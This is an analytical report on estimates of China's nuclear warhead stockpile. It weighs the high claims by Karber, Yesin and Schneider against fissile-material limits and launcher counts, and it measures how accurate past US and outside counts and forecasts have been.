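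The magazine seems to have adapted its figures from a 1986 article in *Navy International* by an American, Bradley Hahn. Hahn wrote that 44 per cent of China's nuclear weapons were bombs, 34 per cent strategic missiles, 20 per cent tactical missiles and 2 per cent mines. *The Trend* gave 40, 34, 25 and 1 per cent. Karber's evidence was therefore probably a 25-year-old American estimate that had reached him through several intermediaries. According to Lewis, Karber later removed the figure of 2,350 from his slides but replaced it with annual production figures from the same source.

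### Testing the claim

A bad source doesn't prove the number wrong, so a stronger test is whether China had enough material for that many warheads. Kristensen calculated in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would require 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium and 45 to 75 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The best estimates at the time were that China had 1.8 tonnes of plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium.

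Some of the limits that Karber's critics calculated in 2011 were too low. Lewis thought China had enough plutonium for probably no more than 375 warheads, and 700 at most, assuming 4 to 8 kilograms in each. In a 2009 post on Arms Control Wonk, he had assumed 3 to 5 kilograms and got as many as 930 from the same stock. Kristensen thought China produced only enough tritium to maintain about 300 weapons. FAS now counts 620 warheads, and Zhang has raised his plutonium estimate to 2.9 tonnes. But even at 3 kilograms each, 3,000 warheads would need three times that much plutonium.

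The estimate of 3,000 warheads also didn't match the number of launchers. Kristensen counted nearly 180 nuclear-capable missiles and aircraft, so 3,000 warheads would have meant about 17 for each. The Georgetown study reached its total by treating all of China's missiles as nuclear, including short-range types and the conventional DF-21C.

The students had also misread some satellite images. They identified a valley south of Kunming as a base for the DF-31, apparently because of a post on a Chinese military forum. Kristensen placed a picture of the launcher over the satellite image and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. He thought the site looked more like an ammunition depot.

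In August 2012 General Robert Kehler, then the head of Strategic Command, rejected the high estimates. Kristensen's *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* quotes him telling journalists, "I do not believe that China has hundreds or thousands more nuclear weapons" than US intelligence had been reporting. Kehler put the arsenal at "several hundred". He had access to secret intelligence that neither Karber nor FAS could see, and as a commander who might have to fight China, he had little reason to understate its arsenal. But he was endorsing the intelligence agencies' estimate, so he would probably have missed anything they missed.

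### What the project got right

Karber was right that the tunnels were real and that hardly anyone in the West was studying them. His students located several of them and worked out roughly which missiles each held. Kristensen, one of his sharpest critics, called the amount of information they had collected impressive. The Pentagon first highlighted the tunnels in its 2011 report on China, and some of its officials said this was partly because of Karber's work. By 2023 it was reporting that China had thousands of underground facilities of all kinds.

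Karber admitted, "I don't have the slightest idea how many nuclear weapons China really has", and added that nobody else in the arms control community knew either. Lewis objected that estimates of fissile material narrow the range. He was right, since these estimates ruled out 3,000 warheads, though they couldn't distinguish 240 from 400.

### Yesin's estimate

Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces, made another high estimate in 2012 without using the tunnels. He started from fissile material, as Weitz (2012) explains in *Trilateral Nuclear Complexities*. He thought China might have made 40 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium and 10 tonnes of plutonium, enough for 3,600 warheads. He assumed China kept at least half the material in reserve, which left 1,600 to 1,800 warheads. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Szechuan Surprise*, he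 thought 800 to 900 of these might be deployed.

Yesin's method was reasonable, but his figures for China's plutonium and uranium stocks were probably much too high. They imply 2.8 kilograms of plutonium and 11 kilograms of uranium per warhead. At 2.8 kilograms per warhead, Zhang's 2.9 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for about 1,040 warheads. If China kept half of the plutonium in reserve, it would have about 520 warheads.

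Karber's project translated Yesin's article and made it public. Karber argued that the Russians probably knew more than the Americans because they had helped China with its first reactors. However, Soviet experts left China in 1960, six years before its first plutonium reactor started. Yesin also used his estimate to argue that future American-Russian arms treaties must take China into account, so a high figure suited Moscow, which was reluctant to make more cuts. Yesin was right, though, that China was fitting multiple warheads to the DF-5, and it has since deployed a version that carries them.

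### Today's critics

Schneider (2024), in *Current and Projected Growth of China's Nuclear Arsenal*, argues that both the Pentagon and FAS undercount China's warheads. He calls the Pentagon's figure of just over 500 warheads for May 2023 "mathematically impossible". The Pentagon credited China with 350 ICBMs and 72 submarine missiles, which would need at least 422 warheads at one per missile. That left about 100 for bombers, hundreds of regional missiles and the extra warheads on multiple-warhead missiles.

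Schneider's sum works only if every ICBM has at least one warhead, and it shows how much the total depends on that assumption. If the DF-5B and DF-41 carried as many warheads as FAS now assigns them, they would add 104 to the 422, for a total of 526 before counting any DF-26s or bombers. The Pentagon must therefore have assumed that many Chinese missiles had no warheads. Schneider objects that no nuclear power has ever built silos faster than missiles, or missiles much faster than warheads. This is a fair reason for doubt, but unlike other large nuclear powers, China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles.

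In his 2026 paper, Schneider asks how warhead production could have slowed in 2024 while China was filling silos and enlarging its warhead plants. He thinks the only apparent explanations are Chinese disinformation, perhaps passed on by double agents, and "deep state" analysis in Washington. He doesn't identify any such agent or false report, and there are simpler explanations. For example, rebuilding the plants could have interrupted production, and China may have made warheads for the silos before it loaded the missiles.

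Schneider supports his case with other people's estimates, but most of these describe how many warheads China could build. The following table separates them from claims about warheads that exist:

| Estimate | Year | Warheads | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karber | 2011 | Up to 3,000 | Warheads that might exist |
| Taiwan's defence ministry | 2011 | 450 to 500 | Warheads said to exist |
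| Yesin | 2012 | 1,600 to 1,800 | Warheads that probably exist |
| James Howe, a nuclear weapons analyst | 2019 | 3,878 | Warheads that China has the material to build |
| Swegle and Yeaw | 2021 | 860 to 1,300 | Warheads that China has the plutonium to build |
| Sokolski | 2021 | 1,270 | Warheads that China could have by 2030 |
| Richard Fisher, a China analyst | 2026 | 6,328 to 8,260 | Warheads that China could have by 2035 |

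Swegle and Yeaw say they are estimating the maximum number of weapons China could build, and that they know of no public evidence that it has resumed making weapons plutonium. Schneider quotes their range of 860 to 1,300. At 4 kilograms per warhead, the low end matches Zhang's estimate of China's total plutonium production and the high end matches Swegle and Yeaw's. Subtracting the half a tonne that Zhang allows for tests and other losses would lower the range to about 725 to 1,175. FAS's count of 620 is consistent with all of these figures.

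Sokolski (2021), in *China's Civil Nuclear Sector*, assumes that China would use plutonium from its civilian fast reactors. In the preface, two former senior State Department officials, one from each party, put the potential supply at 1,440 kilograms from the two CFR-600s and 110 kilograms from a smaller reactor. Added to Zhang's 2.9 tonnes, this would be enough for 1,270 warheads at about 3.5 kilograms each. They write that there is "at present no evidence" that China intends to divert the plutonium, but they worry that it could.

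Yeaw, now an assistant secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that China might achieve parity within four or five years. That was also a forecast, and it is compatible with a count in the low 600s. The critics have a better record on forecasts than on counts, since official projections before 2021 proved too low. In 2011 Kristensen saw no sign of a vast expansion, but one began within a decade.

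### What a hidden arsenal would need

The critics' best argument is that when a country hides its weapons, failing to see them is weak evidence that they don't exist. In testimony to a congressional commission, Schneider (2012) quoted the Pentagon's view that China uses "strategic denial and deception" to influence foreign governments. In 2024 he said the United States might not have noticed if China had built secret warhead factories over the previous decade, because China builds so much underground.

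This argument has some historical support. American analysts missed the start of the Jinkouhe enrichment plant, and the public didn't learn of the Yumen silos for more than a year. Karber liked to tell his students about a trip to Russia to discuss American help with securing Russian nuclear weapons. The United States had offered about 20,000 protective canisters for warheads, based on its own estimates, and Russian generals told him they needed 40,000. If the generals wanted one canister per warhead, the American estimate was too low by a factor of two, but FAS's estimate of 240 Chinese warheads would have had to be too low by a factor of more than 12 for Karber's 3,000 to be right.

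Failing to see a weapon is evidence that it doesn't exist only if it would probably have been seen. A single warhead is easy to hide, but the material, missiles and crews needed for thousands of them are harder to hide. A reactor like the one at Jiuquan would have to run at its design power for 39 years to make the missing 6 tonnes of plutonium for 3,000 warheads, and it would give off heat the whole time.

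Missiles and crews would be hard to hide too. If 2,400 of the warheads were on unknown missiles carrying one warhead each, China would need 200 extra brigades of 12 launchers. Even with ten warheads per missile, it would need 20 extra brigades, and analysts know of only about 45 missile brigades. China would also have to recruit, train and house the crews, and build and test the missiles.

However, China could have more warheads without hidden missiles if it put several on each missile analysts already know about. Schneider considers this possible for the missiles in the desert silos. He cites a US Army publication's forecast that the silo version of the DF-31 will carry multiple warheads, and suggests that this could multiply the number of warheads in the silos by five to eight. The extra warheads would need no new bases or crews, so the main evidence against very large numbers of them is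 the limited supply of plutonium.

That limit may become less reliable in the next few years. Making another 2,400 weapons from uranium alone would take nearly 13 million SWU of enrichment. Once its new civilian plants are running, China could do that much enrichment in less than a year if its power stations got their fuel elsewhere. A shortage of material is therefore a much weaker argument against an estimate of several thousand warheads in 2035 than it is against the claim of 3,000 in 2011, where it is strong.

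Some discoveries would strongly support the critics without settling the matter. Evidence of a secret reactor, or proof that Guangyuan or Heping had made weapons material for many more years than Zhang believes, would raise the limit on the arsenal's size. A test flight of a DF-31 releasing several warheads would show that each silo could account for more than one warhead. Finding a group of missile bases missing from every published list would show that China can hide a large force.

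To prove that the additional warheads already exist, the critics would need evidence closer to a count, such as production records, testimony from a credible defector from the organisation that stores them, or a US intelligence finding that the warheads had existed for years. Schneider's 2026 paper contains no such evidence.

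## How accurate the counts of existing warheads have been

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so nobody can measure the error in a count directly. Analysts can only judge accuracy from how far estimators later changed their own figures, how much they disagreed with one another, and how well similar estimates did for countries that later published a total. The worst errors they find this way are about a factor of two.

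### The figure that fell by half

Until 2006, the usual outside estimate was about 400 warheads, a figure from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). The Nuclear Notebook then carried the name of this American environmental group. *China's Nuclear Stockpile and Deployments* (2008), a blog post, quotes a breakdown of about 250 "strategic" weapons for long-range missiles, bombers and submarines, and about 150 "tactical" ones, such as small bombs, artillery shells and nuclear landmines.

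In 2006 the Notebook cut its figure to about 200. The Federation of American Scientists announced that the stockpile "appears to be only half as big as previously thought". The whole difference was a correction, as China had not dismantled anything. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces, 2006* (2006) states that the stockpile had probably not changed significantly for many years.

SIPRI gives two reasons for the cut. In 2004, the Chinese Foreign Ministry claimed that China had the smallest arsenal of the nuclear-weapon states, and in July 2005, the Pentagon published a table of China's missiles by type for the first time. The 2006 version listed 793 to 916 missiles, but only 83 to 126 were of types that outside analysts considered nuclear. With one warhead each, those missiles could account for at most 126 warheads. To reach 400, China would have needed at least 274 bombs, shells, mines and spare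 warheads, and there was very little evidence of those.

*Chinese Nuclear Forces and U.S. Nuclear War Planning* (2006), by the Federation of American Scientists and the NRDC, shows that the evidence behind U.S. counts of Chinese warheads had long been weak. In April 1984, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) put the arsenal at 150 to 160 warheads in the summary of a paper but at 360 in one of its tables, which included 165 bombs and 50 nuclear landmines. The DIA admitted that it could not identify any bomb stores at airfields and had no evidence confirming that China had produced the mines. Seven months later, it published a handbook that gave a third figure, 225 to 300, and said there was no evidence that China had a stockpile of tactical nuclear weapons.

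The federation could not explain why the paper had two totals. The missiles in the table add up to 145, close to the figure in the summary, so the summary may have left out most of the bombs and all of the mines. The larger total depended on weapons that nobody had seen.

By 1999 the DIA had also lowered its estimate, to between 140 and 157 warheads. The Pentagon had said publicly in 1997 that China had over 100 warheads on ballistic missiles and more in storage. Outside researchers could have questioned the figure of 400 almost a decade before they dropped it.

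If China had 200 warheads, the old estimate of about 400 was 100 per cent too high. If it had 250, the top of the range in declassified American papers from the 1990s, the old estimate was 60 per cent too high and the new estimate of 200 was 20 per cent too low. These percentages are uncertain because they compare one estimate with another. For example, Kristensen (2006) described a DIA forecast of 818 warheads for 1994 as 100 per cent above the actual level, which implies that China had about 400 warheads that year. If it had only 200, the forecast was more than 300 per cent too high.

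The meaning of "deployed" has also changed. In January 2006, SIPRI counted about 130 deployed warheads, including 12 for a submarine that had never gone on patrol and about 40 bombs for aircraft. Some analysts counted only the land-based missiles and got about 80. China has far more missiles today, but SIPRI counts perhaps 34 deployed warheads because it now includes only those that may actually be on missiles.

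### The gap in 2019 and 2020

In May 2019 the head of the DIA, Robert Ashley, said that China's warheads numbered in the "low couple of hundreds". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DIA Estimates For Chinese Nuclear Warheads*, the Notebook team's figure at the time was about 290. In September 2020 the Pentagon published a count in the low 200s; by then the team's figure had passed 300.

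If "low 200s" means 200 to 230, the team's estimate was 60 to 90 warheads (26 to 45 per cent) higher in 2019 and at least 70 to 100 warheads (30 to 50 per cent) higher in 2020.

Part of the gap may have come from different definitions, since the Notebook also includes warheads for missiles not yet in service. If its 2020 total included about 85 of these and the Pentagon left them out, the two counts could otherwise have matched. But Ashley referred to "the number of warheads the Chinese have", which seems to mean all of them.

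The rest of the difference would come from disagreement about facts, such as how many regional missiles had a nuclear role or whether bombers had one. It isn't clear from later counts who was right, because the Pentagon's increase to over 400 in 2022 may have been partly a correction of its earlier count. The Pentagon's 2020 count was 23 to 33 per cent too low if China had 300 warheads that year, and the team's was at least 40 per cent too high if China had 215.

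For decades outside analysts had criticised US intelligence, and the DIA in particular, for inflating China's arsenal, but in 2019 the analysts' count was the higher one. Kristensen still argued that the DIA's history of worst-case predictions was a good reason to doubt its new forecast that the arsenal would double. That forecast turned out to underestimate the growth.

### Agreement since 2022

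Since then the gap has almost disappeared:

| Notebook edition | Warheads for forces in service | Notebook total | Latest Pentagon count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 440 | About 500 | Over 500 |
| 2025 | 468 | About 600 | Over 600 |
| 2026 | 601 | About 620 | Low 600s |

The totals agree much more closely than the evidence behind them does. The team's figure for forces in service was at least 12 per cent below the Pentagon's count in the 2024 edition and at least 22 per cent below it in the 2025 edition. In 2026 it would still have been about a quarter below if the team had left out the warheads it assigned to the desert silos.

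Two estimates are more reliable than one only if their errors are at least partly independent. For two equally good estimates, the rule is:

error of the average = error of each × √((1 + correlation) ÷ 2)

Suppose each of two estimates typically misses by 30 per cent. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average of the two typically misses by 21 per cent. If one estimator adjusts its total to match the other's, the errors are almost perfectly correlated and the average still misses by about 30 per cent. The Notebook's agreement with the Pentagon on China is much closer to the second case.

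Outside researchers have long depended on US government assessments. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *New Report* that its 2006 estimate was based largely on assessments by US agencies, which it called inaccurate and inconsistent. Researchers can now count silos and garages themselves, but they still rely on the US government for the warhead total. Their work can also influence US assessments, as when the Pentagon credited Kristensen with finding the training silos at Jilantai.

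The team makes its own estimates even when official figures are available. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda kept their estimate at about 4,400, 4 per cent lower. They had years of treaty data on Russian missiles and bombers to support a separate judgement. They have no such data for China, where they must explain a much larger gap between their estimate and the official one.

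The Pentagon may have good intelligence on warhead production, in which case adjusting to its total makes the Notebook more accurate. But if the Pentagon is wrong, the Notebook will probably be wrong in the same direction. Confirming the total would require a count that reached about 600 warheads without using the Pentagon's figure, and Kristensen and colleagues have not been able to produce one.

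### Countries that later published a total

Estimates for other countries are easier to check:

| Arsenal | Outside estimate | Later figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | Within 87 of the later figure | 5,113 | 1.7% |
| Britain, 2006 and 2010 | 200 | 225 | 11% too low |
| Soviet arsenal inherited by Russia | About 20,000 | About 40,000 | 50% too low |

On 3 May 2010 the Pentagon released *Increasing Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, a fact sheet that gave the American stockpile as 5,113 warheads on 30 September 2009. Kristensen noted in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* that this was only 87 warheads away from his team's estimate from February 2009. Some of the difference may not have been an error, since the United States was retiring warheads during the seven months between the two dates. Norris and Kristensen (2010) called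 the official figure "very close" to their own in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2010*.

The accuracy of estimates of the American stockpile is impressive, but it is little evidence that estimates for China are accurate. American officials had announced in 2004 that they would cut the 2001 stockpile nearly in half. In December 2007 they announced that they had done so and would cut another 15 per cent. Analysts also had treaty data on American launchers. They have never had declared cuts, declared launchers or inspection reports for China.

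Even with that much information, a reader could easily have picked the wrong number. The United States also had thousands of retired warheads waiting for dismantlement, and Kristensen put the total of all intact warheads at close to 9,600, which is 88 per cent more than the stockpile, although both figures were reasonable.

Britain is more like China, because its arsenal is small and part of it is in storage. In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists and the NRDC listed the British stockpile at 200 warheads. In May 2010 the foreign secretary, William Hague, put the upper limit for the whole arsenal at 225, according to a press report reproduced in *US has 5,113 nuclear warheads & UK has 225 nuclear warheads* (2010). The 2006 estimate was therefore at most 11 per cent too low.

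Treating the declared number of operationally available warheads, by then fewer than 160, as the total would have given a figure 29 per cent too low. *US Disclosure of Operational Warhead Totals*, a Canadian commentary from that month, appears to do this in its table of world arsenals. Kristensen had avoided the mistake by inferring from Britain's wording that it had a "limited inventory" of other warheads, but nobody outside the government knew that there could be as many as 65.

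China could have a reserve just as invisible, and the Notebook's estimate does not allow for one. If China had 65 spares for every 160 other warheads, the ratio Britain's limits allowed, and the estimated 620 included none of them, its true total would be about 870. But the Pentagon's count, to which the Notebook's total is tied, may already include any reserve.

France is a less useful comparison. SIPRI estimated 348 French warheads in January 2006, and in 2008 France announced that it would have fewer than 300. But France was cutting its bomber force at the time, so analysts can't tell how much of the difference came from error and how much from the cuts.

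The evidence for the Soviet arsenal is second-hand. The figures in the table come from Karber's story about protective canisters for Russian warheads and assume one canister per warhead. But the Russian generals may have asked for more canisters than they needed, and Karber told the story to support his own high estimate for China.

The Soviet Union was more like China in its secrecy than Britain or the United States was. US intelligence watched it more closely than any other country and still, if the story is true, missed half of its warheads. The Soviet arsenal was also dozens of times larger than China's, so warheads could go uncounted in many more places. China's limited plutonium makes an error on that scale less likely.

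### How far off the current figure could be

Kristensen and Korda write only that their figures "contain some uncertainties". Judging from the cases above, China's stockpile in January 2026 was probably between 450 and 850 warheads (27 per cent below to 37 per cent above the estimate of 620), with perhaps a one in five chance that it was outside that range. The range is an inference made for this report, and no organisation has published it.

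At the lower end, China would have made no warheads for the desert silos or for other missiles not yet in service, and the Pentagon's count would be badly wrong. At the upper end, China would have made one for every desert silo and kept a modest reserve. If China had 850 warheads, the usual estimate of its plutonium stock would allow about 3.4 kilograms for each, which is plausible.

An error as large as the one corrected in 2006 would put the true number of warheads at about 310, and one as large as in Karber's story would put it at 1,240. Both numbers are outside the range. The lower one is too low because the error in the old figure of 400 came partly from including about 150 tactical weapons with no known launchers, a category analysts no longer count. The higher one is too high because 1,240 warheads would have only 2.3 kilograms of plutonium each, so China would need either a larger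 plutonium stock than analysts believe or many warheads with uranium cores.

The range of estimates is wide even though analysts know some parts of the force very well. The first public counts of the Yumen silos were accurate to within one silo. Analysts who mistakenly believed that the two newest submarines had extra missile tubes would have overcounted the fleet's tubes by only 11 per cent. China could hardly hide another silo field or a seventh missile submarine for long.

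Mobile missiles are harder to count than those in silos, even for the Pentagon. Its 2006 table gave exactly 20 for the silo-based DF-5 but a range of 19 to 50 for the road-mobile DF-21. Analysts have since used garages and brigade lists to improve their counts of mobile launchers, but these are still less accurate than counts of silos.

Estimates of the number of warheads per launcher are even less reliable. The published estimate for the DF-26 and the desert silos together is 250 warheads, but the true number could be anywhere from well under 100 to more than 600, and the launchers would look the same from above. Estimates of warheads in storage are the least reliable, because analysts have no count of the warheads in the Qinling mountains to compare with their total.

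## How past forecasts of the arsenal compare with what happened

From the 1960s to the turn of the century, most US forecasts of China's arsenal were too high, some of them several times too high. The forecasts of 2019 and 2020 were too low. The following table compares the main ones with the best later estimate, using this formula:

error = (forecast − later estimate) ÷ later estimate

| Made in | By | Forecast | Target year | Later estimate | Error |
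|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Pacific Command | 435 warheads | 1973 | About 130 | +235% |
| 1969 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 80–100 medium-range missile launchers | Mid-1970s | About 65 missiles of all ranges | At least +23% to +54% |
| 1969 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 10–25 ICBM launchers at the earliest | 1975 | None with full range | – |
| 1974 | DIA | 60 DF-5 silos | 1985 | 10 at most | At least +500% |
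| 1974 | DIA | 8 missile submarines | 1985 | 1 | +700% |
| 1984 | DIA | 586 warheads | 1989 | 200–250 | +134% to +193% |
| 1984 | DIA | 818 warheads | 1994 | 200–250 | +227% to +309% |
| 1999 | DIA | 358–464 warheads | 2020 | Low 200s (Pentagon) | About +67% to +116% |
| 2001 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 30 ICBMs aimed mainly at the United States | 2005 | About 20 | +50% |
| 2001 | Intelligence agencies jointly | 75–100 warheads aimed mainly at the United States | 2015 | Depends on which missiles count | – |
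| 2020 | Pentagon | At least double the low 200s (400–460) | 2030 | About 620 by January 2026 | Already −26% to −35% |
| 2021 | Pentagon | 700 warheads | 2027 | – | Open |
| 2021–2025 | Pentagon | 1,000 warheads or more | 2030 | – | Open |
| 2022 | Pentagon | About 1,500 warheads | 2035 | – | Open |

The percentages are rough because the later estimates are uncertain too. For 1989 and 1994, the table uses the range in declassified American papers from the 1990s, not the 400 warheads that outside analysts assumed at the time. For 2020, using the FAS team's higher count of about 300 would reduce the error in the 1999 forecast to between 19 and 55 per cent.

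Pacific Command, which directed US forces in the region, made the earliest warhead forecast in the table. Its forecasts didn't become much more accurate as the target date approached. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1972 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), the command still estimated in its 1972 history that China could have 300 to 550 warheads by mid-1973.

### The missiles that were late

The 1969 joint US intelligence estimate *Communist China's Strategic Weapons Program* said that China could have its first ICBMs in service by late 1972, but that a delay of up to two or three years was more likely. China's first full-range ICBM, the DF-5, entered service in about 1981.

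The agencies had expected China to deploy medium-range missiles in about 1967, and they admitted that its weapons programmes "have not moved forward as fast as we once thought likely". Yet their earliest date for the ICBM gave China only slightly more time for testing than the United States and the Soviet Union had needed, even though China had far fewer engineers and the Cultural Revolution was disrupting its ministries and factories.

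China began deploying the DF-2, its medium-range missile, in 1966, earlier than the agencies thought. Because Chinese roads were poor, the agencies expected China to put such missiles at fixed sites near railways, and they believed they would notice the construction soon after it started. They saw none, so they concluded that deployment had not begun. Their forecast of 80 to 100 launchers therefore started from an incorrect count of zero.

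Five years later the agencies were more cautious. In *China's Strategic Attack Programs* (1974), they counted about 130 nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles, half of them aircraft and half missiles, and reported that the programmes had slowed since 1971. They thought China was probably giving priority to agriculture and basic industry, and that it felt safer now that it could retaliate against the Soviet Union and had better relations with the United States. Pacific Command now expected no full-range ICBM until the late 1970s, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1974 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000). That forecast was still a little early, but much closer than the previous ones.

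### What the DIA would have built

In the same year, the DIA study "PRC Strategic Forces: How Much is Enough?", described in Eveleth's *On Projections* (2022), forecast a huge expansion, to 60 DF-5 silos and eight missile submarines by 1985. China had no more than 10 such silos in that period and only 18 by 2015. It built one missile submarine of its first type, which was a failure, and had no properly working one until about 2010.

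The DIA's analysts acknowledged that they were speculating and began their study with a table defining words such as "probably". They also claimed some insight into how Chinese leaders thought, but Eveleth found no real evidence of that insight in it. The analysts had mostly worked out what would be sensible for China to do.

The analysts judged that a force smaller than their lowest forecast could not survive an attack, and they assumed that China's leaders would therefore build a larger one. The judgment was sound. Eveleth agrees with it and writes that many academics in China do too. But the assumption was wrong, and China built fewer missiles than even the DIA's lowest forecast. The analysts had dismissed a smaller force as useful only as a "psychological" weapon, but Chinese leaders saw nuclear weapons in general that way.

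A CIA office that reviewed intelligence reports criticised the study in 1975, pointing out how little anyone in Washington knew about Chinese military and political thinking on nuclear weapons. The Air Force objected too, and the complaints reached the DIA's director, General Samuel Wilson.

In *China's Strategic Attack Programs*, a memo to Henry Kissinger, Odeen (1973) discussed an earlier joint estimate with the same title. He noted that the estimate focused on what China had achieved "rather than on where it might be going". This reduced the risk of a wrong forecast, but it was of limited use to a government deciding which weapons to build for the 1980s.

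The DIA's argument fits China's behaviour much better today. China has dug 320 silos in the desert and has six missile submarines. One of the most likely reasons is that it wants forces that can survive an attack. The 1974 analysts understood the weakness of a small force, but they could not know that China's leaders would tolerate it for more than 40 years.

### The 1984 and 1999 forecasts

The next big forecast from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is in *Nuclear Weapons Systems in China* (1984), a secret four-page brief. The Federation of American Scientists has published three different totals for the brief's 1989 forecast. Its *DIA Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Forces* gives 592, and its 2019 article gives 596. Its 2006 study with the Natural Resources Defense Council prints every row of the 1989 column, parts of which are illegible in the declassified copy, and those rows add up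 to 586. The 1994 column is legible and adds up to 818.

The DIA had "no direct evidence" of how many warheads China had. It forecast which missiles and aircraft China would have and assigned warheads to them, so each weapon that China never built also added warheads that it never made. This is how the DIA reached 818:

| Weapon | Warheads forecast for 1994 |
|---|---|
| Land-based ballistic missiles | 210 |
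| Submarine missiles | 48 |
| Bombs | 230 |
| Air-to-surface missiles | 250 |
| Nuclear landmines | 50 |
| Unspecified later systems | 30 |

More than two thirds of these warheads were not for ballistic missiles. The air-to-surface missiles were the largest item, although the DIA counted none in 1984. Even now, FAS counts only 20 warheads for missiles on Chinese bombers. The 48 submarine missiles would have needed four submarines with 12 tubes each, but China had only one.

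The Defense Intelligence Agency soon corrected some of its estimates. It had estimated that China had 165 bombs in 1984 and forecast 200 for 1989. In a later paper, written after China sold missiles to Saudi Arabia, the agency estimated that China had 75 bombs and reported that budget cuts were delaying new missiles and warheads.

The DIA's 1984 brief supported its forecast with the size of China's factories, measured from above, which could have produced even more weapons than it predicted. Floor space was a poor guide to output, as it had been for the enrichment plant at Lanzhou 20 years earlier, but this time the analysts knew that capacity wasn't the limit. They correctly wrote that the number of warheads depended on "what the Chinese perceive their needs to be", but they had no way to measure those perceived needs.

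China sometimes used its capacity to produce missiles for conventional weapons rather than nuclear ones. In 1997 the Pentagon predicted that China would probably be able to make as many as a thousand new missiles within a decade, though China might not intend to. By 2006 the Pentagon counted 710 to 790 short-range missiles, many of them opposite Taiwan. The forecast of capacity was fairly good, but it would have been badly misleading as a forecast of nuclear forces, because most of the missiles were conventional.

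In 1999 the DIA made a lower forecast. *A Primer on the Future Threat*, a secret document made public in a journalist's book, projected that the arsenal would grow from 140–157 warheads to 358–464 by 2020. That was too high for 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate passed 400 in 2022 and 500 in May 2023. The forecast looked more than 20 years ahead and was only about three years early. One reason the DIA gave for the growth, that American missile defences would lead China to build more ICBMs, has partly held up.

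In their narrower joint forecast of 2001, the agencies expected China to have 75 to 100 warheads aimed mainly at the United States by 2015. These would be carried by an ICBM force growing from about 20 missiles to 30 by 2005 and 60 by 2010, but China still had only about 20 in 2006. The accuracy of the 2015 warhead forecast is hard to judge because, beyond the 18 DF-5 silos China had that year, the count depends on how many DF-31As one includes and whether they were all "primarily" for American targets.

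### Why the forecasts became too low

After many exaggerated official forecasts, outside analysts began to discount them. In its 2006 study, the Federation of American Scientists considered the DIA's figures for China's ICBMs in 2020 much too high and expected 85 to 100 missiles. By 2022, China had about 140 operational ICBM launchers, not counting the three new silo fields.

When the head of the DIA predicted in May 2019 that the arsenal would at least double within a decade, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that China could do this by putting more warheads on each DF-41 and DF-5, enlarging its submarine fleet and adding a few squadrons of nuclear bombers. These were all extensions of programmes that analysts already knew about, and they did not include the missile silo field that China began building at Yumen ten months later.

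The DIA and the Pentagon correctly predicted that the arsenal would grow but underestimated how fast. In 2020 the Pentagon expected a stockpile in the low 200s of warheads to take a decade to double, but its 2022 report estimated more than 400. Part of that jump may have been a correction to the earlier estimate, but the three silo fields alone were far more than a slow doubling required.

Forecasters in 1974 overestimated how many weapons China's leaders wanted, and forecasters in 2020 underestimated it. In both cases analysts could see missiles and factories but not decisions, and satellite images can show a change in leaders' beliefs only after someone acts on it. Semafor, summarising Zhao's review, reports that the build-up came largely from a belief in Beijing that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

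American commanders have acknowledged their uncertainty about China's build-up. In 2022, General Ferdinand Stoss of Strategic Command said "we don't exactly know" why China was doing it. When asked how many silos would have missiles, Admiral Richard replied that "you got to be humble in your ability to predict this". Eveleth, who quotes both, thinks the US government's observations of existing missiles and silos are probably very accurate, but that long-term forecasts are close to impossible without knowing what Chinese leaders think. He wrote that the silos could hold 0, 36 or 3,600 warheads.

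In March 2025 General Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that "China has outpaced every previous estimate that we've made". This is a fair description of the forecasts made in 2019 and 2020, but China fell far short of American forecasts from 1974 and 1984.

Schneider quotes Senator Tom Cotton as writing that, after so many underestimates, "it's fair to assume that China will move even faster". FAS made the opposite adjustment in 2006 and 2019, when it revised official forecasts downward because earlier ones had been too high. That worked for several years and then failed badly. Adjusting forecasts upward could also fail if China has already slowed down.

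### Whether China will have 1,000 warheads by 2030

The Pentagon first forecast 1,000 warheads by 2030 in its 2021 edition, after the silo fields became public. Two years later it wrote that China was "on track to exceed previous projections", according to the South China Morning Post's *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*. Discussing the 2024 edition, a Pentagon official said the arsenal's growth was "pretty well consistent" with the previous three years, the Arms Control Association reported.

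Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply assumed that the arsenal would keep growing at its 2019 to 2023 rate. If China had about 215 warheads at the start of 2020 and 500 in May 2023, it added about 85 a year. At that rate it would have about 1,070 at the start of 2030 and almost 1,500 at the start of 2035, close to both of the Pentagon's forecasts.

There is no particular reason for China's arsenal to grow at a constant rate, as simple forecasts assume, because China makes warheads for specific missiles and the speed at which it fields those missiles can change. The FAS team's estimate rose from roughly 500 warheads in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2024* to about 600 a year later, and then by only 20 during 2025.

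The forecast is harder to meet after a slow year. From 600 warheads in mid-2024, China needed to add about 73 a year to reach 1,000 by January 2030. From 620 in January 2026, it needs 95 a year. If "by 2030" means the end of that year, 76 a year is enough. The following table starts from 620 and shows three possible rates:

| Warheads added each year | January 2030 | January 2035 | When China reaches 1,000 |
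|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 700 | 800 | 2045 |
| 50 | 820 | 1,070 | 2033 |
| 100 | 1,020 | 1,520 | Late 2029 |

China seems able to produce at the highest of these rates. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Pentagon's estimate had been growing by about 100 warheads a year before the slowdown. China has also enlarged its warhead plants. If the construction interrupted production, output could recover quickly.

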